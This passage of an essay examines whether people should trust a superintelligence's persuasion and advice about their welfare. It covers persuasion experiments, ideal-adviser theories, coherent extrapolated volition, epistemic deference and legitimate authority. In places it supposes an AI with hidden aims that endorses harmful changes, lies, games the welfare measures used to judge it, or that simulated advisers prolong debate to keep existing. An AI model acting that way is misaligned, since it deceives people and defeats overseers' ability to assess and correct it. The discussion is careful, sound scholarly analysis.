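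Current AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

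In the first experiment, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the policy, compared with the control group. Ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points, and the winners of an earlier persuasion tournament moved them 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. The debaters chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win a prize of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

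The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had been coached. The number of checkable claims in the conversations predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants who read a higher proportion of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

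AI systems could also persuade people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories, and one in which they talked people into them. If a system can persuade people of both true and false beliefs, its success in persuading them is weak evidence that a belief is true.

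How strongly people's agreement supports a verdict depends on how often they would have agreed if it had been wrong. Suppose they at first think a verdict on jealousy is as likely to be right as wrong. An ordinary adviser might persuade them 60% of the time when right and 20% of the time when wrong. If they agree with this adviser, the chance that the verdict is right rises from 50% to 75%. A superintelligence might persuade them 98% of the time when right and 95% of the time when wrong, so their agreement would raise the chance only to about 51%. If they still refused to agree after hearing its full case, the chance would fall to about 29%, so their refusal would be stronger evidence than their agreement.

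These numbers are based on the assumption that the superintelligence might argue for a wrong verdict. If people knew it argued only for what was true, they could believe it, but their evidence would then be its honesty and competence, and their own agreement would add nothing to that.

Current systems are far less persuasive than this. Shifting people's views by 13 points on a policy they may have thought little about is very different from persuading them to give up jealousy. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, only 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

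### Approval that has had a chance to fail

People's agreement with a verdict is better evidence if they still agree after time has passed, after hearing the best case against it, and after living with the result. Each of these gives people a chance to reject a mistaken or manipulative verdict. Researchers have tried all three to some extent.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In the charity experiment, the AI no longer had any detectable effect on how much people gave. Waiting therefore removes most of the effect of a single conversation. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a belief that fades is not necessarily false. And a superintelligence that people talked to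 every day could keep renewing its influence, so a waiting period would work best if the superintelligence didn't mention the subject in the meantime.

*Tailored to you* (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This would protect them from an unskilled adviser, but a superintelligence could presumably find a convincing justification for a wrong verdict too. People might do better if a second AI system argued the other side. The persuasion experiments suggest holding both systems to the same short length and slow pace, since otherwise the one that made more claims might win. Even a fair debate would not help if both systems had learned the same mistaken idea of what is good for people.

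In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people followed GPT-4o's personal advice but had no lasting gain in well-being. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. If the researchers had relied on approval alone, counting only how many people took the advice, it would have looked like a success.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if users liked it. OpenAI published both of its accounts within a week or so of the update, too early to report whether these changes worked. Measuring long-term satisfaction should at least catch advice that people come to regret, such as the messages that Claude's users wished they had not sent.

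It would not detect a change that people stopped regretting because the change had altered what they cared about. If the couple could suppress their jealousy for a month and then get it back, they could avoid part of this problem by judging the month afterwards, when they would have their original values and some experience of life without jealousy. They would need to write down their judgement before the superintelligence discussed it with them.

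## The fully informed adviser and coherent extrapolated volition

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if someone fully acquainted with two ways of living prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral duties aside, that one is better for them. Philosophers call people who know both ways of living competent judges. A couple who spent a month without jealousy and then got it back would have lived both ways, so on Mill's view they would be the right people to ask. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Mill's test helped inspire many later theories on which a person's good is what they would want if fully informed.

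### Competent judges and ideal advisers

A superintelligence could be a competent judge of jealousy only if it had been jealous and had loved someone enough to mind losing them. No amount of reading could replace that experience. A machine that could feel as people do might qualify, but it might also have pleasures of its own that made human love seem minor. Its preference would then show only what was good for a machine like that.

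A machine that isn't a competent judge can still collect verdicts from people who are, much as the women on Gilbert's speed dates relied on a stranger's rating. But if nobody has tried a way of living, the machine would have to work out what someone who had tried it would say.

The philosopher Peter Railton bases a theory of welfare on an imaginary ideal adviser, a version of the person who knows everything relevant about their situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Shemmer (2011) summarises the theory in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The definition refers to what the adviser would want me to want because the adviser's own needs differ from mine. For example, a lost walker needs a map. His fully informed self knows the way and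 doesn't need one, but would want the walker to have it.

The theory aims to correct people's ignorance without replacing their values. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) admits that he has some desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard, and that desire would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, better information would change what the person wants, and they would probably welcome the correction. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own aims.

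This would solve the problem in the jealousy example, where the superintelligence gave no weight to the couple's sense of being singled out. Their ideal adviser would have the superintelligence's forecasts and full list of options, but would start from the couple's own values. It would therefore recommend the gentler change unless something it learned altered those values. A superintelligence with quite different values could still help by working out what this adviser would say and reporting it honestly.

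The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks a person's wants determine their good has a reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones. Sobel reports that Enoch compares this to charging a watch's battery, which people do because the watch is supposed to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. So if informed wants are better because they track what is good more reliably, something other than the wants must make it good. A superintelligence might then be able to track that directly, without working out what anyone would want.

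Sobel answers with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has the person cleanse their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. The person's preference still determines which flavour is best for them. The precautions only ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream itself and not to a trace of toothpaste. Sobel thinks information does the same for larger choices, by showing people what they are choosing between.

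### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

Living a different life could change a person's tastes far more than trying ice cream would. The philosopher Connie Rosati thinks this rules out the ideal adviser. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995), she argues that nobody could occupy the hoped-for "bird's-eye" view, a single standpoint that takes in all the points of view a person would have in their different possible lives.

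Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains why with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone has to be sensitive to others to appreciate the first life fully, and comfortable not noticing them to appreciate the second. An adviser who could do both would be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and so nothing to make it prefer either life.

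Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, closely examines the possibility that the adviser could live each life in turn, and calls the whole full-information approach "unworkable". The adviser's verdict might depend on the order of the lives, because living one changes how it judges the next. Suppose a woman's adviser lives first as a soldier and then as a nun. The convent will seem different to it than it would to someone who had never seen a battle. If it had been a nun first, army life would have seemed different instead, and it might have reached the opposite verdict.

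Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. It would live each life without interference from the others, but it would still have to compare them afterwards as someone who remembers being both a soldier and a nun. Remembering the calm of a convent alongside years of fighting isn't much like feeling that calm, so the adviser might misjudge the convent. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute by the online writer Gwern, also reports Sobel's suggestion that the process might drive the adviser insane. A person's outlook also changes with age, so a woman's informed self at 20 might disagree with her informed self at 60, and it isn't clear which she should obey.

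Defenders of ideal advisers have several answers. Norlin points out that Rosati never proves such an adviser impossible, and he suggests that she might accept one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. According to Gwern's summary, Anton Tupa denies in a doctoral thesis that anyone needs to adopt a life's point of view to judge it, and Stephen Campbell holds that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter on the summary imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live through both days to see that Alice's is better.

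These answers work well for the choices people usually face, but less well when someone is choosing between two lives that would turn them into very different people. A superintelligence's most valuable suggestions might involve such choices, since people would need less help thinking of changes that leave them much the same.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people in this way transformative. In *Becoming a Vampire*, which opens her book on the subject, she imagines someone with one chance to become a vampire. They can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, so they can't choose by picturing it. Existing vampires might all recommend the change, but they judge it with vampires' tastes, which the person doesn't have yet. Having a child may be a milder example.

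Zimmerman (2020) argues that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar experiences by inferring from similar ones. For example, someone who likes most soft cheeses can reasonably order a new one. Such inferences are weakest for experiences unlike anything people have tried. People may also choose something because they like novelty. A person who became a vampire out of curiosity would have a reason for the choice, but would not have known whether it would be good for them.

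### Advice from someone too different

Rosati argues that even an adviser who could compare all the lives open to a person might have no authority over that person. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not be moved by what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

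Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the woman wishes she were kinder, her empathetic adviser is telling her how to become someone she already wants to be. This is a good reply for people who have such a wish, but it gives a woman who is content to be tactless no reason to listen.

Full information could also undermine values that people hold. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's observation that human limits, which an ideal adviser would not have, help shape how people value things. Someone who has only one life, and can know only a few people well, may treasure a marriage partly because it took up so much of that life. An adviser who remembered ten thousand marriages might be touched by this attachment but unable to share it.

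At worst, the adviser might think the person better off dead. Sobel compares the adviser to someone imagining severe brain damage. People often think they would rather die than lose most of their mental abilities, and a fully informed adviser might see an ordinary human life in much the same way. Its judgement could depend on the contrast with its own existence and have little to do with how good the person's life is.

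An adviser who made that mistake would not be fully informed. It would be making the same kind of error as healthy people who imagine life on dialysis. An adviser should know that most people never compare their memory or conversation with a superior being's, and so don't feel the lack. But some of what the adviser has could be worth having whether or not people miss it, as objective list theorists would insist, and correcting its forecast would not remove that part of its objection. Even then, the adviser would do better to recommend making the person more like itself than to recommend death.

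Shemmer proposes another restriction, that the adviser can't reasonably want someone to want a thing unless that person could come to want it rationally. Whether they could depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to them. This would limit the advice to what the person could understand, and so exclude some advice that might be right.

### What people would want if they knew more

Railton's theory concerns one person's good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies a similar idea to everyone at once, as a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating it means predicting what Fred would want if he changed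 in certain ways.

Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition has eight clauses. It is what people would wish

- if they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- if they thought faster, which Yudkowsky also uses to cover thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.
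- if they were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to stop hating people. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
- if they had grown up farther together. The prediction has to include people's influence on each other, since nobody matures alone in a padded cell.
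- where the extrapolation converges. If the future depends on a choice that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open.
- where their wishes cohere. This isn't a majority vote, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
- extrapolated as they wish. Before counting Fred's hatred, the AI asks whether he would want it to count.
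- interpreted as they wish. If people would want a different procedure, this one can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky names three things that can make a volition hard to act on. One is spread, which means that the prediction has no single answer. If the AI models a thousand ways in which a woman might learn more and think longer about jealousy, and she keeps her jealousy in 520 of them and gives it up in 480, the AI has learned very little about what she would want. Sometimes a wish to be a better person reduces spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

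Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Similarly, a man might take his wife's jealousy as an insult and its absence as proof that she doesn't love him, so neither would satisfy him.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to them as they are now, and how uncertain the steps leading to it are. Fred's volition about the boxes is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what program he would want a friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of study to answer. The different people he could become would write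 different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those people as himself. He can still contribute something now, since he wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

### Why distance is the hardest problem

An AI can detect spread and muddle in its own predictions. If there is too much of either, Yudkowsky wants it to call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. But a distant volition may look perfectly clear to the AI. All thousand versions of the woman might agree about jealousy for the same consistent reasons, which the woman herself might be unable to follow.

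People would be in this situation with a superintelligence's most surprising verdicts. A verdict might correctly describe what they would want, or the procedure might be faulty, or the AI might have substituted its own values for theirs. In each case, people would hear a conclusion they didn't understand from an AI that said they would agree if they knew more.

Errors can also accumulate over a long extrapolation. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 95% chance of being one the person would have taken. The chance that every step is right is about 77% after five steps and about 8% after fifty. Later steps might correct earlier ones, so the real odds could be better, but the person couldn't tell from the result whether that had happened.

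Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should stop well short of this, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't think the same precautions suit a superintelligence, which might extrapolate far more accurately, but he proposes that it should have less authority to act as distance and spread increase.

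He thinks they should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one can understand now. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. People can still make cheesecake later, when they know more.

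Under this rule, a superintelligence could warn people against a treatment for jealousy on evidence too weak to justify giving them the treatment. But a prohibition can also do great harm. Metzinger's machine, which attributed people's wish to survive to existence bias, could phrase its conclusion as the prohibition "don't have children". Yudkowsky offers a partial safeguard. He would require more agreement to rule out a broad range of futures than a narrow one, and a ban on having children would rule out nearly every future with people in it.

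Yudkowsky notes in the essay that it was out of date within two days. He had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he came to think that the rules about agreement belonged mainly to that description. If the starting procedure required too much compromise, people might never be able to replace it with a better one. This change makes the proposal more flexible, but the protection against incomprehensible instructions might be missing at the start.

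### From a definition to a method

Although Muehlhauser recommends theories like Railton's as a promising basis for machine ethics, the objections to ideal advisers don't necessarily defeat Yudkowsky's proposal. Railton defines a person's good, while Yudkowsky describes a way for an AI to find out what people would want. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, so it is a serious problem for Railton if an adviser can't rank a soldier's life against a nun's exactly. Yudkowsky's method can be useful without defining a person's good, as a thermometer can be useful without showing what heat is, and it may still give good enough advice if it makes occasional errors.

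The method can also use more than one adviser. An AI could model many versions of a woman, starting from different ages and developing in different directions, and let some of them form a parliament that votes and bargains. One member could know a soldier's life and another a nun's, so no one would need to live both or have their memory wiped. The 20-year-old and the 60-year-old could settle their disagreements by voting or bargaining. This avoids most of Sobel's objections, but not his worry about advisers who would think the woman better off dead, since a majority of the parliament might think so.

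No member of the parliament could compare all the lives, so each might overrate its own. If most of the possible lives would drive the woman mad, a random selection would give mad members a majority. Members might also pursue their own interests, for example by prolonging the debate to stay in existence, or by recommending whatever would make her most like themselves. Members modelled in enough detail to vote as she would might also be conscious, in which case the AI could harm them by switching them off.

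The distinction between a definition and a method does not always hold for extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, from an online reference work on AI alignment and other subjects, presents it as an account of what "right" means and names Railton's theory as one of its closest predecessors. Anyone who accepts that account still has to answer the objections to definitions.

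The same page does help with the couple's question of whether to judge the loss of jealousy by the desires they had before it or after. A pill that made someone think it right to murder children wouldn't make murder right, because the standard comes from extrapolating the person who hasn't taken it. Likewise, the couple's standard would be what they would conclude if they learned more with their jealousy intact, and approval that a treatment simply produced in them wouldn't count. But learning changes people too, so someone has to decide which changes count as learning and which are more like the pill.

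### Whether informed people would agree

Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, so how often it acted would depend on how often they did. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory everyone would find. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips, but not intervene over toppings. People's extrapolated wishes may well disagree about jealousy too, and a superintelligence that followed this rule might then have no verdict on it.

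Giving everyone the same facts might not make them agree. If the order in which someone lives as a soldier and a nun can change their verdict, the order in which they hear arguments might change it too. An AI could test for this by repeating the extrapolation with the same arguments in different orders. If a man gave up his jealousy in 97 runs out of 100, the order would hardly matter, but if he did so in 55, his answer would depend mostly on which order he happened to hear. Agreement between people who started with different values would be even more impressive.

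If the AI chose every argument, even wide agreement might show only how persuasive it was. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, and mentions patterns of rotating spirals that might in effect hack a human brain. Spirals are easy to exclude, but it would be much harder to decide whether a moving story about a jealous husband teaches people something or just sways them.

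Informed people might also agree on something terrible. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, however well informed, would happily keep conscious artificial beings as slaves. It proposes giving a veto to the project's contributors, as represented by their extrapolated wishes. If they vetoed the result, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others. If they vetoed that too, the AI would shut down. So even supporters of coherent extrapolated volition would not accept agreement among informed people as sufficient proof that a conclusion was right.

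### Whether to look at the answer first

Yudkowsky later became more cautious about using the proposal. The Arbital page describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI that its builders are very confident they can align, and certainly not for the first such AI they build. The first should carry out limited tasks, and perhaps the second could extrapolate people's volition.

In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted another objection, from Thomas Cederborg, to a parliament in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator when the members can't agree. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the random choice then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than having nothing. They would do better to give that 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to build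 hell. Yudkowsky added that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement extrapolated volition anyway.

Even if the procedure worked, people would still have to decide whether to review its result before letting the AI act. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence. If they gave it their own values, it would fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. If they wisely have it extrapolate their volition instead and look at the result first, they see a future with hardly any glorious deaths, are horrified, and cancel something they would have come to want. If they don't look and have made a mistake in the program, the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

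Arbital suggests that a single person might inspect the result and answer only yes or no, so that the builders could not adjust the result to suit themselves. The inspector would probably reject a world of paperclips. But a Greek inspector might well reject a world without battles, and a modern inspector who saw a world without jealousy would have to guess whether rejecting it would be the same mistake.

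## Bostrom's proposal to defer to a superintelligence

An inspector who rejects a world without jealousy trusts their own judgement over that of a mind that knows far more. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposes a rule that seems to favour the superintelligence's judgement, the principle of epistemic deference. He argues that on most topics a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely to be true than people's, so people should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible".

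The argument's premises are that a superintelligence would be right more often than people, and that it makes sense to adopt the beliefs of someone who is right more often. Most people act on the second premise when they take a doctor's word about a rash. Bostrom applies the argument to the choice of a superintelligence's goals. People may not know what they truly want, what is in their interest or what is morally right, so instead of writing down their best guess, they could leave some of the thinking to a mind that is better at it. Coherent extrapolated volition is one way of doing this.

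Bostrom qualifies the principle with "probably", "most topics" and "whenever feasible", and EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes it as a rule of thumb. These qualifications matter because a superintelligence might not be more likely than people to be right about welfare, for example if it has never felt anything.

The principle also concerns what a superintelligence believes, but people would hear only what it told them. A mind with excellent beliefs could lie, or judge people's lives by a standard of its own. Bostrom recognizes this danger, since in the same book he defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People therefore need some reason to trust a superintelligence's aims before its superior knowledge is a reason to believe what it says.

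### Facts, forecasts and values

Suppose a superintelligence tells the couple that jealous partners separate more often than others, that the two of them would feel relieved without jealousy, and that they would be better off. Believing it about separation rates is much like believing a statistician. The couple can't easily check in advance whether they would feel relieved, but they could find out later. Whether they would be better off also depends on how much it matters that they feel singled out by each other, and measuring their feelings later wouldn't settle that.

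Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". A moral realist may think ethics is a cognitive pursuit, in which case deferring to a superintelligence on values could be as reasonable as deferring to it on physics. But people would still need evidence that the particular superintelligence was good at ethics. They can test its physics with experiments, but they have no set of ethical answers that everyone accepts to compare its judgements with.

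The couple can get a great deal of help from the superintelligence without deferring to it on values. They could tell it how much they value being singled out and ask which change would be best for them. In the earlier example, full removal brought 10 more pleasant days a year than the gentler change, so it is better only if the sense of being singled out is worth less than 10 pleasant days a year to them. They need not decide whether it is worth 25 days or 50, because the gentler change is better either way. They would rely on the superintelligence for the forecasts and the list of options, and supply the values themselves.

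This works less well when people don't know what they value, or when nobody can describe an option to them well enough for them to value it. They may then have little basis for judging the option except the superintelligence's endorsement.

### What an endorsement is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far an adviser's endorsement should change someone's mind. Suppose people think a radical change to human life has a 1% chance of being good for them. They also think there is an 80% chance that their adviser is honest, meaning that it tries to tell them what is good for them by a standard they would accept. An honest adviser endorses 95% of good changes and 2% of bad ones. An adviser that isn't honest in this sense has other aims, and it endorses half of the good changes and half of the bad ones. The Lady 3rd in Yudkowsky's novella would count as an adviser with other aims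 even if she never lied, because she judges human lives by her own standard.

In 10,000 hypothetical cases like this, the change is good in 100 and bad in 9,900. Honest advisers consider 80 of the good changes and endorse 76, and they consider 7,920 of the bad ones and endorse about 158. Advisers with other aims endorse 10 good changes and 990 bad ones. Of the 1,234 endorsed changes, 86 are good, or about 7%.

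The endorsement has made the change seven times as likely to be good, but it is still probably bad. Greater competence would hardly help. Even if honest advisers never made a mistake, the chance that the change is good would rise only to about 8%, because advisers with other aims would still endorse the same 990 bad changes. If people had no doubt about the adviser's aims, but it still made mistakes at the original rate, the chance would be about 32%.

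More generally, let h be the chance that the adviser is honest, and suppose that honest advisers are never wrong. If advisers with other aims still endorse half of everything, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a change is good by

(1 + h) / (1 − h).

If people are 80% sure that an infallible adviser is honest, its endorsement of a claim increases the odds that the claim is true ninefold, and more intelligence can't increase them further. For the endorsement to raise a claim's probability from 1% to 50%, people would have to be 98% sure that the adviser was honest. Doubt about a superintelligence's aims therefore limits what it can prove by giving its word, however intelligent it is. It could still prove some things without relying on its word, for example by giving a mathematical proof that people could check.

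The size of the limit depends on the assumed numbers. If people had initially given the change a 30% chance of being good, the original adviser's endorsement would raise this to about 76%. That starting chance is closer to the case of an unfamiliar medicine for a disease that everyone wants to cure. If advisers with other aims endorsed only 5% of changes, an endorsement would raise a 1% chance to about 23%, or to 45% if honest advisers were infallible, so competence would matter much more. But if advisers with other aims endorsed every bad change and no good ones, an endorsement would raise the 1% chance to only about 3%.

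People may also be wrong about the starting estimate of 1%. Healthy people underestimate how good life on dialysis is, and they might underestimate how good life without jealousy would be for similar reasons. If someone's starting estimate is too low, their final estimate will be too low even if they do the calculation correctly.

If a second, entirely independent adviser, equally reliable and equally likely to be honest, also endorsed the change, the chance would rise from 7% to about 36%. However, two systems trained in similar ways on similar text might well share the same wrong aims, and then the second endorsement would add much less.

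### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of what someone who trusts an adviser should do with their own reasons. According to preemptionism, the verdict of a recognised authority replaces those reasons. According to the total evidence view, the person should add the verdict to their own reasons and give it a lot of weight.

The main argument for replacement is the authority's track record. If it is right more often than I am, I will be right most often by copying it rather than compromising between its view and mine. But someone who weighs all the evidence properly will usually reach the same belief. Suppose a superintelligence gets 90% of yes-or-no forecasts right, a woman gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the superintelligence is right about 86% of the time, so she should normally side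 with it on either approach. The two approaches differ when she has information that the superintelligence lacks, such as a promise her husband made her in private.

Lange worries that people who replace their reasons will lose this kind of information. Because an AI system is usually right, they may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who drops her own diagnosis for an unexplained one may also no longer understand her patient's illness. People who get most of their information through the system may be unable to tell when it has gone wrong.

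On Lange's account, people should therefore withhold deference, or reconsider it, in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. This default is so strong that the rule seems closer to replacement with exceptions than to an open weighing of all the evidence. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for being authorities, although some that read medical images come close.

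Under these rules, the couple should probably defer on separation rates and on how relieved they would feel, if the superintelligence has a good record on such questions. They should not defer on whether they would be better off, because it has had no way to show that it judges this well. They may also have a reason it lacks, since they know what it is like to be singled out.

Another view, epistemic heed, applies even to a superintelligence known to be well-meaning. It responds to a worry that the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman take from Aristotle. Good practical judgement is part of living well, and people lose it if they stop using it. A judge who lets software choose offenders' sentences, for example, may gradually lose the ability to choose them. Supporters of epistemic heed recommend that people reason for themselves as far as they can, then carefully consider the superintelligence's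 opinion and its reasons. If they disagree with it, they should ask where they might have gone wrong, and tend to follow the superintelligence where it is clearly superior.

A critic could object that a correct answer doesn't become more correct because someone worked through it first. Supporters reply that people go for walks even when driving would be quicker, because they want the exercise. The comparison is convincing for decisions such as choosing a career, but less so for choosing a cancer treatment, where most patients mainly want to get better.

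If this worry is justified, a superintelligence that cared about people's welfare would sometimes keep its opinion to itself, as a good teacher does. It would also have to count people's loss of practice as a harm caused by its advice. But epistemic heed requires people to understand the reasons behind a verdict. If they couldn't, they could only defer or refuse to.

### Authority that people cannot assess

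Deferring to someone's opinion is different from giving them the power to decide. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold such power, even over a limited range of questions and even if it sincerely tried to do its job. Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds.

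The most promising argument for a superintelligence's authority comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On his account, an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A mountain guide has authority over climbers who want to get down alive, because they are more likely to survive if they follow the guide than if they argue. They don't need to understand the guide's reasoning. But according to Rost, Raz limits legitimate authority to cases where people can judge for themselves how well the authority performs.

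Central banks usually meet this condition. Legislators may know much less about monetary policy than the bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders, and eventually replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still use the other checks. With a superintelligence, Rost expects the checks to fail together because they all depend on people being able to judge its performance.

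A superintelligence's record could be hard to judge because it might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also foresee which measures people would use and influence the results. If people judged it by average life satisfaction and the average rose by a point, the superintelligence may have improved their lives, or it may only have found a way to make them report a higher number. To tell the difference, they would need to understand how the measure relates to their welfare at least as well as the superintelligence does.

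This is a serious problem for judging broad and gradual effects on welfare, but it matters less when the result is obvious, such as who survives an epidemic. Rost also distinguishes opaque reasoning that better research tools might reveal from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning people would be unable to follow.

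### Whether a correct verdict gives a right to act

Even if a superintelligence correctly judged that people would be better off without jealousy, and people knew the judgement was correct, the superintelligence might have no right to remove their jealousy. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to assume that knowing best is enough to give someone authority over others. To illustrate the difference between expertise and authority, Rost cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but did not let the estimate determine the sentence.

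Another objection, from the philosopher Philip Pettit, applies even if the superintelligence never overrules anyone. Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. Someone with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. People who could not challenge or restrain a superintelligence would be in the same position.

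But refusing good advice harms people too. If the superintelligence is right about jealousy, every year that people hesitate brings more sleepless nights and ruined relationships. Much of this harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as children who grow up with their parents' quarrels. An adviser that stayed silent for fear of being paternalistic would be partly responsible for that harm.

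This is a good reason for the superintelligence to give its advice clearly and for people to take it seriously, but it doesn't justify acting without their consent. A patient who refuses an operation may lose ten years of life, yet most people think the surgeon must accept her refusal if she understands what she is refusing. This is harder to apply to a treatment nobody can understand, because nobody could give either an informed refusal or fully informed consent. People might still consent to treatment by an adviser they had good reason to trust, as patients do when they leave the details to an anaesthetist.

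Some changes, such as removing jealousy from all future children, would affect everyone, so individuals could not each decide for themselves. A superintelligence might report that humanity would want such a change if it thought carefully. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, consider more modest tools that use language models to summarise what a population thinks. They argue that there is no single collective will to measure, only more or less reasonable representations of it, and that each method depends on its designers' choices. On their view, such summaries can help people reflect but should not make binding decisions. A superintelligence's report about humanity's wishes could therefore prompt a public debate about jealousy, but it should not be treated as settling the question.

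### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies already have to decide what a model should do when a user wants something that may be bad for that user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have, asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It also asks Claude to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. In the constitution's example, a user wants Claude to fix a software bug in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way.

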